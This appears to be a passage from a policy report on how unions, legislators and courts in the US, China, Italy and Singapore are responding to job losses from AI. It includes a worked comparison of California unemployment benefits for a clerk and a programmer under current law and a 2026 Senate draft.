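In New South Wales, the levy rose to A$1.20 a trip and will last until 2030, so passengers are paying for the end of a system that had kept their fares high. On the East Coast docks, someone hired in late 2026 starts at $30 an hour while an experienced colleague earns $54, although the new worker reaches the top rate after four years of regular work. A gain for one union can also take work from another. In 1971, the West Coast dockworkers wanted to pack containers that Teamsters members were packing, and the two unions' presidents had to negotiate how to divide the work.

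The exclusion of newcomers matters most for AI. Unions have often accepted staff cuts as long as employers make them by not replacing people who leave. AI has so far affected hiring more than layoffs, so a deal like the 1960 one could protect every current analyst at a bank and still leave next year's graduates without jobs.

### Who has these assets?

Every group that won had a union or owned a valuable licence. The dockworkers and Hollywood writers could also stop production, but the taxi owners could not. Strikes matter less for train crews because Congress can forbid them, as it did in December 2022. When workers needed a new rule or public money, the outcome depended on whether officials were friendly to them, which is why train crews succeeded and California's truck drivers failed.

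Most white-collar workers exposed to AI have neither asset. About 10% of American employees belonged to a union in 2025, but only about 6% of those in private firms did. The share is below 5% in computing and mathematical jobs and a little under 10% in office and administrative support, where many of the members work in government offices. Secretaries and programmers therefore have more similar rates of union membership than their pay and education would suggest.

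Some of the most exposed professionals would find it hard to organise. Federal law does not protect the right of managers and supervisors to form a union, so most marketing managers and computer systems managers lack that protection. Analysts and programmers can usually join a union, but if they strike, it may take weeks to hurt their employer because the software they have already written keeps running. AI could further weaken the threat of a strike by doing part of the strikers' work.

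Programmers may have their best chance if they organise while employers still need them. The West Coast dockworkers negotiated in 1960, when ships still needed large gangs and employers were willing to pay to change the work rules. A union formed after most of the work has gone has much less to bargain with.

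## What have governments done so far about jobs lost to AI?

Governments have mostly tried to speed up AI. By early December 2026, the US Congress had passed no law to compensate workers displaced by AI, though members had written many bills. A few American states require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs, and Chinese courts have made some dismissals more expensive.

### What legislators propose

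The widest evidence comes from Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Japan, India, Brazil and most large European countries, between January 2023 and April 2026. They then sorted the speeches in four steps:

1. Word lists in many languages picked out 19,411 speeches that mentioned AI, automation or similar technology.
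2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read these and kept the 5,317 that connected the technology with work.
3. For each of those, it recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both.
4. It also recorded up to two responses that the speaker proposed.

The model did not know the speaker's party, although the speech itself could sometimes give it away. A human coder labelled 538 speeches as a check and agreed with the model 97.8% of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. Agreement fell to 85.8% on another 190 speeches, which the researchers had chosen because they were hard to classify. The model was slightly less accurate about responses, but its errors are far too small to explain the gap between the most and least common ones:

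| Response | Share of all mentions | Most common topics within it |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39%); adoption, productivity and public services (31%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright and creative work (36%); safeguards against displacement (27%) |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees (46%); research and specialist skills (29%) |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support (64%); shorter working hours (36%) |

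The second category is broader than what this report calls restriction, because it also includes consultation with workers and rules designed to leave room for innovation. Safeguards against displacement make up only about 6% of all responses (27% of 21.8%). Copyright and creative work get more attention, which fits the organisation explanation. Musicians, writers and actors had unions and lobbies before AI arrived, and many publishers and record companies want the same copyright rules.

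Compensation may be rare partly because most of these countries already pay unemployment benefit, so legislators there have less need to propose new schemes. Few people had lost jobs to AI by April 2026, when the data end. AI and work was also still a minor subject, rising from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to about 0.6% in early 2026.

The study shows that legislators hardly discussed compensation for anyone. It does not record whose jobs they had in mind, so it cannot show whether they worried more about lawyers than about clerks.

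### Party positions, and the silence of the radical right

Parties differ little in how often they discuss AI and work, but a great deal in what they say about it:

| Party family | How its speakers describe AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat, in about nine speeches out of ten | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat | Regulation and enablement about equally |
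| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Christian democrats, liberals and conservatives | Mostly an opportunity | Enablement |
| Radical right | Mostly an opportunity | Enablement |

Almost all the talk of compensation comes from the left, but even the radical left prefers regulation. In 2025, for example, a speaker from Canada's left-wing New Democratic Party argued that AI could replace workers and linked this to employment insurance. That same year, a British Labour speaker accepted that AI would displace people but proposed skills programmes and free AI training.

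Chueri and Törnberg find that parties in government are somewhat more favourable to AI than opposition parties, even after accounting for ideology and country. Ministers have to answer for growth and often buy AI for public services. A party may therefore become less critical of AI once it wins power, though the study compares different parties rather than following the same ones into office.

Radical-right speakers describe AI as an opportunity about as often as the mainstream right does, and as a threat only slightly more often. This is surprising, because workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that parties fit new issues into arguments they already make. A nationalist party can easily say that the country must not fall behind its rivals in technology, but it would find it harder to demand that unions have the right to negotiate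 over software, since it has rarely campaigned for workplace regulation.

The research on voters suggests another reason. Many people hurt by automation blame immigrants or foreign competition, and the radical right already campaigns on both. It can win these voters without offering them anything on AI, and attacking technology companies could alienate its supporters in business. That would change if voters began to blame the companies by name. Chueri and Törnberg also expect that visible job losses could lead radical-right parties to take up AI.

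### What Washington has done

Federal policy favours AI adoption. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed mainly at faster innovation and more data centres. It also directed the Labor Department to study AI's effects on jobs and to use existing funds for rapid retraining, but created no new benefit.

Tax law also gives employers a reason to prefer software to staff. A company that pays an employee $100,000 owes another $7,650 in payroll tax, but it owes no payroll tax on an AI subscription. Since 2025 companies have also been able to deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. They could already deduct wages immediately, so the change mostly removes a disadvantage that machines used to have. Thomson Reuters reports that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, wants depreciation rules that treat AI and labour more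 equally.

Members of Congress have begun by proposing to track layoffs related to AI and to pay for training. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, found six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly dealt with AI's effects on workers, according to its brief *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. The Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed one of them, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require companies and federal agencies to report layoffs related to AI to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Other bills would pay for training through pilot programs, grants or tax credits for employers.

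GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or predict which workers will lose their jobs next. It also questions whether pilots and grants could grow fast enough if AI displaced many people quickly. The history of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) supports both doubts, because the causes of layoffs were disputed and payments came late.

The bills became more ambitious in the second half of 2026, after the parliamentary data end. In August, Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. Representative Greg Casar's office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes how it would work:

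- A large AI company would pay tax on either the value of the tokens it sells (the small pieces of text that language models process) or its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher.
- If an employer runs a freely downloadable model to cut its workforce costs, the employer would pay instead.
- The revenue would pay for jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care.
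- The tax rate would rise with unemployment, so that the program could grow when more people needed work.

The tax has an advantage over TAA because workers would not have to prove why they lost their jobs. But much of the work on offer would be in construction and care. A laid-off secretary or financial analyst may not have the skills for these jobs or may not want them, so the program could help other unemployed people more than those displaced by AI.

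In September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to make the AI industry pay for training and a stronger safety net through a new AI Horizon Fund. His office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects statements of support from the presidents of the Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers, and of the American Federation of Teachers. This is the kind of cross-class coalition that Busemeyer and colleagues thought possible. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo also supports the bill and drew on the experience of trade: "We can't leave workers behind — as we have in the past".

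Some on the left would rather slow AI down. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt new data centres. According to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, Sanders wanted the halt to last "until we protect working people". An industry group replied that the halt would destroy hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. Fortune (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. In September Sanders and Casar proposed to ban superintelligent AI, for reasons that go well beyond jobs.

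Data centres are a convenient target for opponents of AI because they are easier to see than an office clerk's lost job. Each stands in a particular town, where neighbours worry about their electricity bills, pollution and water. Fortune reports that anger over power prices helped Democrats win elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025. Opposition to AI can therefore be strong in particular places even though job losses are not concentrated there.

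Democrats have not settled on one approach. By August 2026 they had about half a dozen competing plans, according to NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*. The main measures on jobs, federal and state, stood as follows in early December:

| Measure | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Data collection | Bill, with sponsors from both parties |
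| Great American AI Act | Layoff rules and monitoring of jobs, within a wider AI law | Bipartisan draft |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Training and benefits, paid for by the industry | Bill |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Unemployment benefit | Draft |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Tax and public jobs | Bill |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Restriction | Bill |
| New York layoff form | Disclosure | In force since 2025 |
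| Connecticut AI act | Disclosure | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Disclosure | Signed; takes effect in July 2027 |

Federal action could also remove protections for workers. *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, explains that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would affect how companies manage layoffs. But the act would also override state AI laws, which contain most of the rules that workers have won so far. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

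### An old benefits plan for a new problem

On October 23, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act with Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, and two other senators. Wyden had tried to open TAA to service workers in 2004.

Most of the draft concerns ordinary unemployment benefit, which eligible workers can claim whatever the cause of their layoff. Each state runs its own system, and the draft would set minimum standards for all of them. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, more than double the November 2026 rate of 4%.

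Only part of the plan is specific to AI. Under its Transition Wages program, people displaced by technological change could receive up to 26 extra weeks of support while they retrain. Blake also cites a report that income support could last up to two years in total. Wyden proposed a separate tax on data centre operators and an end to several of their tax breaks to help pay for assistance to workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

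Wyden had wanted most of these reforms before the AI boom. In April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the Senate Finance Committee (2021) published proposals that already included 26 weeks of benefits and replacement of 75% of lost wages. Senator Bennet's office (2025) summarised a bill with the same standards in July 2025. Fear of AI gave supporters another argument for the reforms, much as trade deals had once given them an argument for TAA.

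The 2021 proposals also included an allowance of $250 a week for people outside the normal system, such as those looking for their first job. The 2026 draft has a jobseeker's allowance too. If it covers the same people, it would suit AI's effects better than most other bills, because a graduate who can't find a first job has no lost wage to insure.

### A clerk and a programmer in California

The replacement rate, which is the benefit as a share of the lost wage, measures how much the draft would change for particular workers. California pays half of a person's average weekly wage in their best recent quarter, up to $450 a week. That cap has applied since 2005, according to Counsel Stack, which reprints the state's law, and the California EDD, the state agency that pays the benefit, confirms it for 2026.

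Suppose a clerk earns $40,000 a year and a programmer earns $120,000, both at a steady rate. The formula gives

clerk: 0.5 × $10,000 ÷ 13 = $385 a week

programmer: 0.5 × $30,000 ÷ 13 = $1,154, reduced to the cap of $450 a week.

The benefit replaces 50% of the clerk's old wage of $769 a week, but less than 20% of the programmer's $2,308. Anyone who earned more than $46,800 a year gets the same $450 a week.

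The draft text of the Senate Finance Committee's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would raise the share from one-half to at least three-quarters. It would also require each state to set its cap at two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage or higher. California's average was $1,789 in early 2025, according to CWCI's *SAWW Increase to Require A California Workers Comp Benefit Bump in 2025* (2025), so the cap would rise to about $1,193:

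| | Clerk, $40,000 | Programmer, $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost weekly wage | $769 | $2,308 |
| Benefit now | $385 (50%) | $450 (19.5%) |
| Benefit under the draft | $577 (75%) | $1,193 (52%) |
| Increase per week | $192 | $743 |
| Increase over 26 weeks | $4,992 | $19,318 |

The programmer would gain almost four times as much money, although the clerk would still have the higher replacement rate. Most of the difference comes from the cap. If Congress raised the share to 75% but left California's cap alone, the clerk's benefit would rise to $450 and the programmer's would not change. These figures use the 2025 average wage, and the real cap would probably be higher by January 2028, the latest that states could comply.

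With higher caps, a benefit for everyone would do much more for well-paid workers, even though its rules wouldn't single them out. That could make the plan more attractive to professionals but harder to defend to a public that would rather help people without degrees. Supporters could answer that the clerk would also gain a good deal, and that better-off voters may defend a system more firmly if they expect to use it.

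California's $450 cap is also a small test of the class explanation. The state has more programmers than any other, yet its legislators have not raised the limit in more than twenty years, even though it hurts professionals most. If the cap had kept up with prices, it would now be more than $750. Employers are probably one reason for the delay. According to the California EDD, they pay unemployment tax on only the first $7,000 of each employee's wages, so a new employer pays $238 a year for either a clerk or a programmer. Larger benefits would require higher taxes, and the state's fund already owes the federal government billions of dollars.

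### States ask employers to admit it

States have done more than Congress, but mostly to gather information. Connecticut has followed New York in asking employers about AI's part in layoffs. Since October 2026, employers there have had to disclose in layoff notices any connection with AI or other new technology. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, expects little from such questions until states define what counts as an AI layoff.

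California's SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, goes further. From July 2027, employers must tell workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, relocation or closure. The state will publish a quarterly summary and study how AI affects hiring. The hiring study could matter more than the notices, because employers don't have to give notice when they stop recruiting trainees.

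The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the law, one of four bills on AI at work that Newsom signed together. He had twice vetoed union-backed bills to require human drivers in driverless trucks. Reporting layoffs costs a company far less than keeping a driver. The law does not pay or protect the people laid off, but it does create a public record that a legislature would need if it later wanted to direct aid to them.

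Other state laws allow only licensed humans to do certain work, such as therapy. Clerks and programmers have no such protection, so for most white-collar workers the government's response to AI amounts to counting job losses better.

### Jobs in the 2026 midterms

Blake reports that in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, nearly 80% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to protect workers in the age of AI. Respondents could say this without giving anything up, so the result probably overstates how much people would pay for that protection or how far it would change their vote.

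The November elections support this caution. Candidates from both parties talked about jobs lost to AI, as well as data centres' effect on electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the news site Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

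Nobody has yet compared the results in places with more and less exposure to AI, as economists did for imports and robots after 2016. Such a comparison may show little difference even if AI affected the results, because the clerical jobs exposed to AI are spread so evenly across places.

The result changes the bills' prospects. When Wyden published the draft, Republicans controlled the Finance Committee and Blake thought it was unlikely to pass. Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to lead it from January 2027. Democrats can then hold hearings and bring bills to a vote. To become law, the bills will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, and most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate.

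### China, Italy and Singapore

China promotes AI at least as eagerly as the United States. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the government called for AI to spread through almost every part of the economy by 2030, but also told officials to assess the risk to employment. Arbitrators and courts have provided some of the clearest protection for individual workers.

In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man named Liu, who had collected map data for a technology company since 2009. The company switched to automated collection with AI, closed the department and dismissed him. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when a major change in objective circumstances makes it impossible to carry out. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was not such a change, because the company had chosen to do it, and that the company could not pass the ordinary risk of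 new technology on to its employee. In April 2026 a court in Hangzhou publicised a similar ruling about a man who checked the output of AI systems. His employer had dismissed him when he refused another post at 40% less pay.

These rulings do not forbid employers from replacing people with AI. A lawful dismissal costs about a month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful one costs double, so a worker with ten years in the job gets about twenty months' pay instead of ten. Employers can avoid the larger sum if they retrain the worker or offer a reasonable alternative. Because the employer pays the compensation, the government needs no new program or tax. But the rule does not help graduates who are never hired, and it offers little to workers whose fixed-term contracts run out. It applies to employees of any class, although both men in these cases did technical work.

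An Italian court reached the opposite result. In November 2025 the labour court in Rome upheld the dismissal of a graphic designer whose company had reorganised and begun to use AI for some of the design work. Italian law allows dismissals for genuine economic reasons if the employer has no other suitable post, and the company was in financial difficulty. The two rulings are therefore hard to compare, because the Italian court might have ruled against a profitable company and the Chinese court might have ruled for a failing one. Like most office workers in Europe, the designer was protected only by general employment law, with no rules specific to AI.

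Singapore has adopted AI quickly while also giving money to the unemployed. Its parliament and Taiwan's discuss AI and work more than any others that Chueri and Törnberg studied. In April 2025 the government began paying people who had lost their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months if they looked for work or trained. The scheme covers job losses from any cause, but only for people who had earned an average of S$5,000 a month or less, which includes many clerks and excludes most well-paid programmers and analysts. This is close to what the public preferred in the deservingness experiments, and it does not fit the idea that governments will help professionals first.

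### Will the response grow stronger?

Some people expect governments to do far more for white-collar workers than they did for factory workers. Professionals vote at high rates, give money to candidates and know how to get journalists' and officials' attention. If many of them lost their jobs at once, federal income tax revenue would also fall, because the best-paid tenth of American taxpayers pay about 70% of it.

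Others expect governments to discuss AI job losses at length but do little about them. Employers can shrink an office over many years by not replacing people who leave, so no single month brings enough losses to force a vote. Meanwhile, legislators can show concern through hearings, commissions and reporting rules, which cost little and offend few employers. American secretarial jobs disappeared in this way, and secretaries got no special program.

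The two forecasts partly depend on different guesses about speed. Congress showed in March 2020 that it can act within weeks. When the pandemic closed businesses, it added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit and covered self-employed people for the first time. The California clerk would have received $985 a week, or 128% of the old wage, and the programmer $1,050, or 46%. Congress chose a flat sum largely because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's wage, so low-paid workers gained the most relative to their wages.

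A sudden wave of AI layoffs could bring a response similar to the one during the pandemic, and it would probably help both clerks and programmers because governments would have no time to distinguish between them. But employers did not choose the pandemic, and they wanted the same rescue as their staff. Companies that save money with AI would have reason to oppose the taxes that pay for the benefits.

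Up to December 2026, both the job losses and the government response looked more like the secretaries' case than like 2020, so the second forecast fits better so far. It would be wrong if unemployment among office workers rose quickly, or if a few large employers in contested states closed whole offices and named AI as the reason. If neither happens, the Warner-Hawley reporting bill probably has the best chance of passing in the next Congress, since it has support in both parties and needs very little money.
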